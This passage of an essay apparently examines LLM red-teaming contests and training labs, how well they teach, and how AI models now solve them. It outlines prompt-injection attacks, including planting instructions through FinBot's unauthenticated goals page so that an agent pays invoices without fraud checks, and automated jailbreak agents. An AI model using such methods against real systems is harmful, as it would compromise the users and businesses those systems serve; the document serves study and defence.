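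*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a later contest in which participants attacked AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up on Gray Swan's site.

| Venue | Duration | People | Attempts | Mean per person | Prizes |
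|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible | 400 days | 1,674 | 214,271 | 128 | None reported |
| HackAPrompt | May to June 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | About 210 | $37,500 |
| Gray Swan and UK institute | 30 days | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan follow-up | Three weeks | 464 | 271,588 | About 585 | $40,000 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable. For example, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks, and HackAPrompt allowed teams of up to four. Participation was also more unequal than the means indicate. In the follow-up contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or nearly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414. One person created the most widely effective attack template and adapted it to 21 of the 41 scenarios.

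The rules strongly influence what entrants practise. Entrants solved nine of HackAPrompt's ten challenges within the first few days. Because shorter prompts earned more points, many then worked on shortening attacks that already succeeded. The winning team spent days on trial and error, much of it on the ninth challenge. At one stage their prompts made the model produce the required phrase with a full stop at the end, which didn't count, so they looked for ways to remove it.

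Schulhoff and colleagues defend requiring an exact phrase because an attacker who wants an application to call a tool may also need exact text. That is a fair point, and controlling a model so precisely takes skill. But a client paying for a security test would probably want the team to report the flaw and look for the next one.

Gray Swan entrants could earn money for the total number of successful attacks, for speed or for being the first to break a target. This encouraged them to attack many targets, whereas HackAPrompt encouraged its entrants to perfect a few attacks.

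The entrants' level of experience is unclear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls them expert red teamers in one place and a global community of security researchers in another. Dziemian and colleagues say that their contest was open to people with varying levels of experience and that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence.

People can now compete regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has run its indirect injection contest repeatedly from late 2025 to August 2026 and has added a three-week bug bounty on agent software that companies have in production. The report calls this the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but the company behind the Beam model is one of the challenge's sponsors.

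### What the counts leave out

The number of participants depends on what counts as participating. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which describes a contest to find harmful output from image generators, reports that 214 people tried at least one prompt but only 88 submitted any. At HackerOne's event, fewer than half of those who registered took an active part. It is unclear from AI Goat's event list whether its figures refer to registrations, attendees or active participants.

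Success rates depend just as much on which prompts are counted. HackAPrompt had a practice area, where 7.7% of prompts worked, and a separate form for official entries, where 83.2% did. Most people presumably submitted only prompts they had already seen succeed. Quoting only the second figure would make the entrants look far more skilled, or the models far weaker, than the first figure suggests.

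Adding up the figures from different venues also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the number of LLM red teamers. An enthusiast in Hyderabad who went to three AI Goat events, played on Crucible and entered two Gray Swan contests would count six times. Researchers can't easily remove these duplicates because people use different account names, or none.

Anonymity also makes it hard to see whether anyone improves. HackAPrompt's practice area recorded 560,161 prompts without linking them to individuals, so researchers can't follow one person from a first attempt to a first success. The official entries identify users but leave out most failures. Crucible's records link attempts to accounts, so Dreadnode could check whether people do better on their fifth challenge than on their first. But the people who reach a fifth challenge are probably those who did well on the earlier ones.

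Readers can learn very little about people's jobs from the counts. Adversarial Nibbler's participants were anonymous, so its organisers used general statistics about visitors to their website in place of data on participants. They aimed their publicity at academics, offering them a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish. A contest with cash prizes probably attracts a different group, and a free workshop at a professional summit probably attracts another. None of these groups is a random sample of the people employers might hire to test AI systems.

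Organisers could fill some of these gaps with little extra work. Those running the SANS workshop already asked for a name, an email address and, optionally, an employer on the certificate form. They could also have asked whether the person's job involved security testing and whether they had attacked an LLM application before. If participants agreed to be emailed again, the organisers could ask them six months later whether they had attacked one at work.

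## Do the platforms produce capable red teamers?

A free lab increases the supply of LLM red teamers only if people take part, they learn something, the skill carries over to systems they haven't seen, employers recognise it, and more competent people end up doing the work. Losses compound at each step, so if half of the participants made it through each of the four steps after taking part, 1,000 participants would produce about 63 working red teamers. The 50% rate is only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the real rates for any of these platforms.

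Participation is the best-documented aspect of these platforms. Thousands of people have tried the exercises, and GitHub says more than 10,000 developers have played its Secure Code Game, although that figure goes back to 2023 and includes seasons without an LLM. But participants may get little practice. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts, and GitHub expects its season on agents to take about two hours.

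### Do people learn from capture-the-flag exercises?

There appear to be no controlled studies of learning on AI Goat, FinBot or Crucible, and Feng and Baker-Robinson report no results for their Portland State course. The closest evidence comes from general security teaching, and much of it is weak.

Ridwan, Radiyah and colleagues (2025) made the most relevant comparison in *The Effectiveness of Capture The Flag as a Network Security Practical Intervention*. They split 60 undergraduates on a network security course into two equal groups. One group spent two weeks on a capture-the-flag competition, while the other did instructor-guided exercises on similar tasks. Both practised for four hours a week. The competition group then scored 85% on the final exam and 88% on a practical test, compared with 75% and 78% for the other group. Its average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.0 on a five-point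 scale, and the other group's rose from 3.1 to 3.4.

A ten-point advantage after eight hours would be impressive, especially over another kind of hands-on practice, but the paper has problems. It calls the study quasi-experimental, which normally means that researchers didn't assign people at random, and then says that they did. Several standard deviations in its tables make no sense, apparently because a spreadsheet read decimals as times of day and turned 0.60 into 60 minutes, or 0.0417 of a day. Once converted back, the figures imply that the comparison group's gain in confidence was statistically significant, although the paper reports that it wasn't. The statistical errors affect the confidence scores and not the exam marks, but they are a reason to want a second study before relying on this one.

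*Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) studied a three-day competition for students across the Netherlands, which was repeated with computer science students at one university. It found no clear evidence that participants improved over time. Participants who liked this kind of teaching didn't necessarily do well, nor did doing well necessarily go with becoming more interested. Three days is a short time in which to detect improvement, so this is only weak evidence that nobody learned. More usefully, the paper points out that players get the same score for solving a challenge whether they learned the technique there or had known it for years.

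Testing people beforehand would help separate these cases. *Teaching and Learning Cybersecurity Using Capture the Flag* (Schafeitel-Tähtinen and Lazarov, 2025) surveyed university students in Finland and Czechia before and after an exercise and found increases in knowledge, skill, confidence and interest. But a before-and-after survey can't show whether another kind of lesson would have worked as well. Students who have just finished an enjoyable exercise may also overrate their abilities.

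Enjoyment is a particular problem because it fades. *Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives* (Gwenhure and Nam, 2025) reviews 12 studies of security training that used game elements. Most of the training was short, and researchers measured its effects before the novelty wore off, which Gwenhure and Nam estimate takes about four weeks. Ridwan's competition lasted two weeks, well within that period. Gwenhure and Nam found almost no evidence on whether the training changes people's behavior in the long term.

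Control groups are rare in some parts of the field. *Cyber Security Educational Games for Children* (2025) found 57 papers that reported experiments, only five of which used a control group. Children's games differ greatly from professional training, but designers of both face the same temptation to test only on willing players, who may not be typical. In a National University of Singapore course described in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020), 37 of 120 students agreed to take part in the study.

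A capture-the-flag exercise can probably teach network security, at least for a few weeks, and perhaps better than an ordinary lab. The effect could be smaller for LLM attacks, because their success depends partly on chance, which makes the feedback less reliable.

### Does the skill carry over to real systems?

GitHub says its game is meant to build an instinct for spotting dangerous patterns in real products, rather than to teach one exploit. This implies that skills learned in the game transfer to real products, which is plausible within limits. Exercises give people practice in three things professionals do: rewording an attack that fails, working out from a refusal what the system is checking, and using one discovery to reach the next.

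Some evidence also suggests that security practice can change what people do at work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment by Lee and colleagues, who put gamified phishing training into employees' ordinary working weeks. The trained employees became better than the control group at detecting and avoiding phishing. However, they were tested on the same kind of task they had practised. This result may not carry over to LLM red teamers, who may have to test a shopping assistant one month and a medical records agent the next.

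Capture-the-flag exercises also leave out much of the job, because they cover only the attack. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it. One safety researcher described starting the day by reading about new threats. He then met colleagues to design a test plan, set up an environment and ran the simulated attacks. Afterwards he analysed the results, wrote a report, and took the problems and suggested improvements to the relevant departments.

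Deciding what to test is one of the parts it leaves out, and this can matter as much as skill at attacking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. To test how much the instructions matter, the researchers rewrote each of five real sets for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

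Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks a test covers is a design decision, because the instructions limit what anyone will find. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designer has already made that decision. The attackers in the experiment were AI models, so the exact pattern may not hold for people. A higher success rate also doesn't mean the attacks found the failures that matter most.

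Professional teams have methods for choosing what to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team uses a structured set of threat categories to guide its operations, which target whole systems and not only models. Someone who has solved every challenge on a platform may never have had to choose which of 30 features to test in a week.

Red teamers also have to deliver bad news. A participant who worked for an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues about a test in which his team made an AI system invent weather disasters. Managers first thought the results might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. He said this was because they wanted the defenders to win. An exercise that rewards every successful attack prepares players poorly for this kind of reaction.

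### Who decides what counts as harm?

Red teamers make social judgements as well as technical ones. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red teaming with early content moderation on social media. Social media companies first relied on their own employees' gut feelings about what to remove, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. They warn that AI companies could repeat these mistakes if only their engineers decide which failures to look for.

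Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research write that employees who do red teaming may have little training in language, culture, history, law or ethics, though they say their essay doesn't rest on a particular empirical study. Majumdar and colleagues say nearly the same about "most" employee red teamers. The wording is so similar that the two papers may share a source, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

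The interviews in China provide some direct evidence. Few participants used research on real users to decide what might cause harm. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, participants gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to customers of the company's own shop. However, the researchers chose people who had dealt with harmful AI content and excluded two whose work didn't involve harm to users, so the findings apply more to safety red teaming than to the security testing that FinBot and AI Goat teach.

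Security testers still need to judge harm, because a client has to know which failure to fix first. A FinBot learner who leaks vendors' bank details gets the same points whoever the vendors are. In a real report, it would matter whether they were large companies with fraud departments or self-employed cleaners who could miss a rent payment.

A company that recruited only from the leaderboards would miss some people who are good at finding harm but would never think of joining a hacking exercise. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real use, argues that members of the public can expose failures across languages and cultures that specialists might not consider, even without expertise in attacks.

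Training more people on the platforms won't necessarily lead to more good jobs if companies can get much of the work done cheaply or for nothing. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies are increasingly trying to move red teaming from employees to outside vendors, often overseas. Anthropic used several hundred untrained crowdworkers in an early project, and more than 2,000 volunteers took part at DEF CON in 2023. Some outside experts receive credits to use the model, or prestige, instead of money. Workers interviewed for *AURA* (2024), a study of people who review harmful content, said that others noticed red teaming only when a model produced something harmful.

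The work can also be distressing. *Reality Check* says organisers should have psychological protections in place before anyone signs up. Practising on fictional invoices spares learners this distress, but it doesn't prepare them for a contract that involves reading violent or sexual material all day.

### The platforms' reply

These platforms offer more than flags to capture. Guided labs explain each flaw, and defence exercises require learners to look for its cause. The table compares an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise with what the newer platforms add.

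| Part of a professional test | Ordinary flag exercise | What guided labs and defence exercises add |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | The designer has set it | Little |
| Working out the threats | The title or category often gives a clue | AI Goat 2.0 has a threat modelling workbench |
| Finding and varying an attack | This is the main task | Example prompts and hints |
| Measuring reliability | One success earns the flag | AI Goat learners repeat an attack at three defence levels |
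| Repairing and retesting | Usually absent | FinBot's last lab and GitHub's season on language models |
| Reporting | The flag replaces the report | Little |
| Judging who would be harmed | It doesn't affect the score | Little |

The reply is most convincing about repair, because someone trying to block an attack has to work out which part of the system allowed it, and that knowledge should be useful on other systems. It is less convincing about threat modelling, because the labels on AI Goat's labs reveal many of the answers.

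Organisers could ask for more than a correct flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams use LLMs to solve security challenges. In 2025, solved challenges counted for only 30% of the basic score, while creativity counted for 50% and the quality of the team's presentation for 20%. Teams also had to submit records of their work, and got no points for a challenge if the records didn't show how they reached the correct flag. An LLM lab could similarly ask for a one-page report on how often the attack worked, who it would harm and what the owner should change. However, someone would have to read each report, whereas a program can check a flag automatically.

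### Are employers looking for these people?

Evidence of demand for LLM red teamers is weaker than the publicity suggests. GitHub cites a poll by the security news site Dark Reading in which 48% of security professionals expected agents to be the top route for attacks by the end of 2026. It also cites a Cisco report that found 83% of organisations planned to deploy agents but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in companies feeling unprepared.

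Even if both figures are accurate, they measure companies' concern, not job openings. A company that feels unready could hire a red teamer, train a developer, buy a guardrail, pay a consultancy for two weeks or postpone launching its agent. The surveys don't show how many would choose each option.

Figures for the whole security profession don't settle the matter either. Gwenhure and Nam, like many who write about security training, say that demand for professionals far exceeds supply. The four works they cite for this date from 2018 to 2023, so they can offer little evidence about jobs testing agents. Broad workforce surveys, such as those from the certification body ISC2, would help much only if they separated LLM testing from other security work, because a country could be short of network administrators and still have more than enough people who can jailbreak a chatbot.

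Counting job adverts would be difficult because many people do this work under another title. Of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed, five were internal red teamers and two worked for outsourcing firms. The rest were five university researchers, three engineers who also did red teaming, a product manager and an outside expert. The team recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, so the proportions may not be typical, but they suggest that a search for vacancies titled "AI red teamer" would miss much of the work.

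More than half of the participants in the same interviews had less than a year's experience of red teaming. One said his company looked for particularly capable users of AI products, trained them and placed them among its professional red teamers. That route doesn't depend on a certificate. It may become less common as the work matures, but for now an employer who needs testers might reasonably promote a curious employee who knows the product.

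Employers who do want to hire from outside have to judge the value of a candidate's practice. A flag from a local lab is easy to fake, and a workshop certificate may only prove attendance. Competence is also hard to certify because there are no agreed criteria for judging AI red teaming, so two rigorous exams could test for quite different jobs. An employer would probably learn more from a sample report on a practice target, followed by an interview about how the candidate tested it, than from a badge.

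### From free labs to paid courses

AI Goat's creators already use the free lab to promote paid training. In October 2026, a notice on the AI Security Consortium's website advertised their appearances at c0c0n, a security conference in Kochi that also offers training, and their DEF CON course in Bahrain the following month. The notice invited people who couldn't attend in person to practise on the free version.

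An instructor can ask why a learner chose one target over another or reject a vague report, which a free lab can't do. It is unclear whether instructors on the Bahrain course do this. The website's evidence of the creators' teaching is a quotation from an unnamed past student, who praises an earlier workshop as a practical deep dive.

SpecterOps, known for a tool that maps how attackers move through corporate accounts, launched a course with OpenAI in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, reports that the course has eight hours of material on building, attacking and defending LLM systems. Its labs include threat modelling, an advantage over most capture-the-flag exercises. Participants get 30 days of access to the course and a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

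Eight hours is not much practice for three large subjects. Ridwan's students had as much for network security alone, in a course they were already taking. OpenAI also benefits if security teams learn on its models, since they may later use them at work. These are good reasons to ask for results, but this course is too new to have long-term results.

### Who gets left out?

Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. AI Goat can now run in Google Colab, and GitHub's game runs in a browser, requires no installation, and is free for up to 60 hours a month. The free service has rate limits, so a player who sends too many prompts has to wait.

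Money matters more once learners want a teacher, and most of the world's practitioners cannot take the Bahrain course at any price. People who work shifts or look after children may also struggle to find a free evening, let alone six days for a conference. Employers could solve much of this by letting staff practise during working hours.

GitHub says that players can type their prompts in any language, which helps, but Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI red teaming still happens in English. An attack written in Hindi or Arabic may also fail because a small local model handles those languages less well, and the learner may wrongly conclude that the defences worked. Employers would also lose out if these learners were excluded, because the learners are well placed to find failures that an English-speaking team would miss.

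Competition itself puts some people off. Gwenhure and Nam found that leaderboards and time pressure often made participants anxious or led them to disengage.

Women may also be underrepresented. Only two of the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed were women, which they link to the wider gender imbalance in China's technology industry. AI Goat's event figures don't show whether its audiences include a larger share of women.

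### A study that could measure the effect

A randomised trial could test whether practice on these platforms improves professional work. Researchers would recruit, through employers, testers and developers who had never attacked an LLM application at work. The employers would give them paid time to take part, so that people with no free evenings could join. Half would spend 12 hours over six weeks on guided labs from AI Goat or FinBot, and the other half would spend the same time on their employer's existing security training.

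That comparison matters because few employers are choosing between a lab and no training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study in which Glas and colleagues compared a redesigned exercise with the one the organisation already ran. People learned the same amount from both, but the new version took less time. Comparing the redesign with no training would have missed this, and probably made the redesign look better than it was.

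Everyone would then spend a day testing an unfamiliar application, such as an agent that books hospital appointments. People with no connection to the platforms would build it, so that it didn't resemble the labs. Participants would get a short brief from a fictional client and no hint about how many flaws there were. They would agree the scope, write a threat model, test the system and submit a report. Markers who didn't know which training each person had received would score:

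- the serious flaws the person found, and any false alarms;
- how close the reported success rate of each attack was to the rate when the researchers ran it 100 times in new sessions;
- whether the proposed repair stopped the attack without breaking normal use;
- how well the report explained who would be harmed, with patients and hospital staff among the markers.

Participants would take the test before the training, just after it and six months later, when the novelty had worn off. The researchers would need three applications of similar difficulty and would vary their order between participants. They would also keep the underlying models fixed throughout the study.

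The study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance threshold. Allowing for a quarter to drop out raises this to 86, or 172 in total. Ridwan's groups of 30 could reliably detect only effects of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The researchers should also try to test the people who gave up on the labs and count them in their original group. Otherwise they would be comparing the most determined lab users with everyone else.

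Platform logs could help explain the result. A follow-up study at Tampere University, which ran from November 2025 to May 2026, used a code to link students' survey answers to their records on a practice platform, so the analysis didn't need names. The same method could show whether people who retried their attacks or repaired more flaws did better in the final test. It couldn't prove that these habits caused the improvement, since better testers may be more likely to have them.

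Measuring the effect on jobs would take many more people. If 20% of the comparison group went on to test an LLM application at work within a year, and the labs raised this to 30%, detecting the difference would require roughly 290 people in each group. Even then, some of the lab users might have taken work that equally capable people would otherwise have done. To find out whether the total number of competent red teamers had grown, researchers would also have to track, over several years, how long employers took to fill these roles and how good the resulting tests were.

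## What are the exercises for once AI systems can solve them?

Because a program can check a flag, a challenge can test an AI model as easily as a person. In June 2025, Dreadnode turned the training challenges on Crucible into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Some models solved challenges that most human players had failed, so anyone who teaches with these challenges has to ask what people should still practise on them.

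### Seventy Crucible challenges

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 challenges from Crucible. Each model received the same goal description and starter code as a human player. It then wrote Python programs, ran them, read the results and tried again, for up to 100 steps. A run succeeded if Crucible's server accepted the flag. Nearly all the models had ten runs at each challenge.

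The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which Dreadnode had used as the target in ten Crucible challenges that March, solved none.

Only 28 of the 70 challenges are prompt injections. Others involve fooling an image classifier or finding a pattern in data. The paper gives an average success rate of 49% for the main group of 20 prompt injection challenges. One passage applies this figure to all 12 models, but it matches the average for the six best, and the average for all 12 is about 31%.

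Together, the models solved 46 challenges and left 24 unsolved. The unsolved challenges include four prompt injections (passphrase, librarian, popcorn and extractor2), as well as brig1, brig2 and both audio challenges. Dreadnode rates extractor2 as easy, and 99 of the 444 people who tried it had solved it, so a difficulty rating meant for people is evidently a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

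A challenge called turtle shows the opposite pattern. Only one person solved it when it first appeared, at a Singapore competition in October 2024, but three models each solved it in one run out of ten. One of them was Llama 4 Scout, which solved only seven challenges in all. To solve turtle, it showed the target some insecure code and asked for a more secure version, and the target wrote code with a different flaw.

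The paper also claims that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges, but this is much less convincing. It puts the average human solving time for brig1 at 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 days, which presumably includes sleep, work and weeks away from the challenge. Dreadnode's earlier study of Crucible gave a median of 22 minutes for solved challenges.

The models also submitted 73,182 wrong flags, including 803 in a single run. One of these contained the words "IWillNeverAttemptThisChallengeAgainWithThisRateLimit". Crucible can reject made-up flags immediately because it has the correct ones to compare them with, but in a test of a real product, somebody has to work out which of a model's findings are true.

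### What newer models can do

The models tested in AIRTBench are now more than a year old, and current models may well solve challenges that defeated them. More recent evidence comes from general security competitions, although these mostly don't involve attacking LLMs. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues competed in the 2025–26 season and draw on it in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). At the qualifying round of DiceCTF 2026, AI systems solved nearly all the challenges on exploiting compiled programs, a category that players had thought was one of the safest from AI. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three that AI didn't solve were an 8 GB challenge that organisers had to hand out physically, a console video game, and a task that involved tricking the organisers in person.

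Before a beginners' competition, the organisers told the researchers that LLMs weren't much help and that the event needed no policy on them. The researchers later built an agent as an experiment, and it solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes.

Macaulay and colleagues also cite tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026. The best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest. This is useful support from outside the competitions, since much of the paper's other evidence comes from its authors' own observations and three interviews.

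None of this shows that a current model could solve brig1 or FinBot's labs. But according to the paper, AI systems solved cryptography challenges first partly because those challenges are easy to represent in text and code. Most prompt injection exercises are entirely text, so their designers have little reason to expect them to be harder for AI systems to solve.

### People and models on the same team

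Some organisers have made AI part of the exercise. The 2025 competitions that Xi and colleagues studied had three tracks. Beginners had five weeks, with tutorials and demonstrations, to build agents for five challenges that ChatGPT could already solve. The standard track had 16 challenges and lasted ten days. Experts had three months to build fully autonomous agents for 50 challenges. All three tracks used ordinary security challenges, such as breaking weak encryption, and didn't involve attacking an LLM.

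Teams on the standard track could choose how to divide the work.

| Form of teamwork | Who chooses the next step | Teams | Challenges solved per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People and a model, in conversation | 17 | 1 to 8 |
| Autonomous | An agent, after people have built and started it | 2 | 5 to 6 |
| Hybrid | People and an agent, passing work between them | 3 | 5 to 9 |

Hybrid teams solved an average of 7.7 challenges and autonomous teams 5.5. The paper gives 2.7 for the human-in-the-loop teams, but its counts for the individual challenges add up to 54 solutions, or about 3.2 per team. Either way, five hybrid and autonomous teams are too few to show that agents caused the difference. Xi and colleagues warn that the teams that built agents probably already had more experience. The table also leaves out 16 teams that produced no valid solution.

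The conversation logs are more useful for judging what people practised. In 29 of 48 conversations, the model led in finding the flaw and planning the attack, and these conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. People and the model reasoned together in only seven, which averaged about ten rounds. An LLM labelled the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked. The study didn't test the entrants before and after, so it can't show how much they learned, but someone who asks for a solution and pastes it in gets very little practice at attacking.

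In the beginners' track, 17 of the 18 teams built a simple agent that ran a command, read the result and chose the next command. All 18 added reliability measures, such as detecting when the agent was repeating itself, and 14 added safety rules, such as stopping it from reading the flag directly. These students may have learned less about exploiting programs than earlier classes did, but they had to think about how an automated tester can go wrong.

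### FinBot as a test for a code analyser

Vulnerable software can also test the tools meant to find flaws. Praxen is an automated analyser that compares an agent's code with its remit, a written list of what the agent may and may not do. Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026) covers the early demonstration version of FinBot. The analyser found that the code fully enforced one of the remit's 15 rules, partly enforced four and failed to enforce ten. It reported 15 flaws and rated five critical.

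One critical flaw is an administration page where anyone can add instructions to the agent's goals without logging in. The analyser also found that an attacker could combine several flaws to insert an instruction, get the agent to mark an invoice as paid without a fraud check, and leave no audit log.

This analysis of FinBot is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the analyser would do elsewhere, because the code reveals some of the answers. A comment beside the goals page reads "This is intentionally vulnerable", and the repository includes a walkthrough of the attack. Praxen cites both. The remit also reveals the flaw the designers planted, by forbidding anyone to add instructions through a field called custom_goals. The remit is in a folder of examples, so somebody probably wrote it for this analysis.

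A fairer test would remove the comments and the walkthrough and include a repaired copy of FinBot. If the analyser reported the same flaws in both copies, its findings would be worth little.

Praxen also flags the walkthrough for demonstrating the weaknesses without fixing them, and recommends removing the page for changing the agent's goals. That is good advice for a finance company, but following it here would remove the exercise. Readers need to know what the software is for to decide which of the 15 findings matter.

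### Why published targets wear out

Learners need hints and solutions, but a target becomes less useful for testing models as its solutions spread. Macaulay and colleagues say that challenges designed to resist AI last a competition cycle or two. Somebody then publishes a solution, which ends up in the training data for the next models. A model with internet access can also look up a solution during a test, as GPT-5 did when NIST tested it. The agents in AIRTBench had internet access too, and almost all the challenges were public.

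Unique flags like AI Goat's don't solve this, because a model can still repeat a published attack. Dreadnode has published the benchmark's code and data from the runs. This lets other researchers check the results, but it may also help future models pass.

It is hard to tell from a score how well a benchmark still measures attacking skill. If a new model solved 60 of the 70 challenges, it might be better at attacking, or its training data might contain more about Crucible. Replacing the model behind a challenge can make a memorised solution less reliable, but scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable.

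Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones even when nobody has published a solution, because there is certainly something to find. A professional tester may spend days on part of a product that turns out to have no serious flaw.

The difference is smaller when designers copy real flaws. In Macaulay and colleagues' paper, a co-author who has played since 2014 says that researchers often find a flaw in a live product and recreate it as a challenge. Players then learn a realistic attack but skip most of the search for the flaw. Designers could surround the flaw with thousands of lines of harmless code, but the paper reports that this mainly exhausts people, because models read large programs much faster.

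Maintainers who want to test models could keep some targets private and stop using each one as a test once they publish it. They would need to keep building new targets, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Published targets remain useful for teaching, since learners who haven't read a walkthrough can still learn from the exercise even if a model has trained on it.

### What should people still practise?

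One view is that machines should take over routine attacks and people should learn to direct them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent designed to work this way. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks and reports the results. The operator can concentrate on what to probe, and according to the paper, work that took weeks takes hours. In a trial against Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of the attacks succeeded, and no one had to write code.

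Srivastava and colleagues at the technology company Infosys also favour combining automated attacks with human oversight. They argue that manual red teaming is too slow and expensive to repeat often. If they are right, exercises should shift towards designing tests, checking automated findings and judging the consequences.

Dreadnode sells automated testing, so the time savings it reports need independent confirmation. The Llama Scout trial also concerned harmful content, such as guides to deploying ransomware. A high success rate there is good evidence that the agent can get forbidden text out of one model, but much weaker evidence that the agent could test a payment system and recognise which failure would cost someone their wages.

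Macaulay and colleagues argue that people should keep practising by hand because models often fail silently, with a confident wrong answer, and people who have always relied on them won't sense that anything is wrong. In one exercise, an AI assistant gave a plausible but wrong account of a ship's route, and the participant discovered the mistake only by going back to the coordinates and doing the calculation by hand.

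Two interviewed players, identified by pseudonyms, described how people can miss out on learning. Jammy had meant to learn cryptography but found that the model could do it all, so he didn't really need to. Elmer helped run an event for younger players with an assistant that could explain ideas but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to get answers from it, failed, and lost interest instead of attempting the challenge themselves.

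These accounts can't show how common the problem is, and the paper also describes a case where an AI assistant helped. At a 2026 competition, a participant had to write attack code using only printable characters and didn't know that a technique for this existed. An assistant named the technique and explained the general approach without supplying the flag, so the participant could keep working. The paper's coauthors openly disagree about how much weight to give the harm and the benefit.

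Both sides agree that people have to check what machines produce, but they disagree about how much hands-on practice a checker needs. Some practice seems essential, because learners who have once forgotten to switch on retrieval in AI Goat's poisoning exercise are more likely to question an agent's report that the model resisted an attack. It is less clear that they need to collect 40 flags by hand to learn to question such reports.

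An instructor could combine both kinds of practice by giving learners the demonstration version of FinBot and Praxen's list of findings, with a few false ones added. The learners would have to reproduce each real flaw, reject the false findings and rank the real flaws by the harm they could do to vendors. Comparing learners who had already done attack labs by hand with those who hadn't would also test the disagreement directly.

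Macaulay and colleagues recommend that competitions meant for teaching generally allow AI, and that those meant to rank people restrict it and try to enforce the restriction. RitzSec, an online competition, allowed limited use but banned solutions produced entirely by AI. Its organisers required write-ups from teams eligible for prizes, interviewed the top teams and looked for invented flags. They banned about 100 teams. Few volunteer organisers could do that much checking, and without it an employer can't tell from a leaderboard whether a candidate or a model did the work.

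### When the strongest models are restricted

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The case for restricting them is strong because a provider can't easily tell a volunteer who maintains a vulnerable platform from a criminal who has downloaded one.

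Learners can practise directing an AI attacker without the most powerful model available, and most probably won't notice much difference. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 62% of its runs on Crucible's main group of prompt injection challenges.

Maintainers have more to lose, because if they can't run the strongest models against their own labs, they can't find out which exercises those models would solve or whether the labs' isolation would hold. Testers with access will also get practice supervising tools that volunteers have never used. If training does shift towards supervision, people outside the approved group could fall behind.

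The cost of running models can keep volunteers out even when the rules allow them to take part. According to Macaulay and colleagues, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a European competition in October 2025. Claude's runs in AIRTBench cost an average of $6.70 each, so all 700 would have cost about $4,700. A volunteer project would struggle to pay that every time a new model came out.

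Open-weight models are one alternative, as they were for Hugging Face's investigators, but they may be less capable. DeepSeek R1, the best open-weight model in AIRTBench, solved 29 challenges, while Claude solved 43.

OWASP could also ask OpenAI to give a few named maintainers access to the model, so that they could test the labs and publish the results without sharing the model. OpenAI would then have to trust OWASP's judgement about volunteers whom OWASP may know only from Slack and a weekly call.
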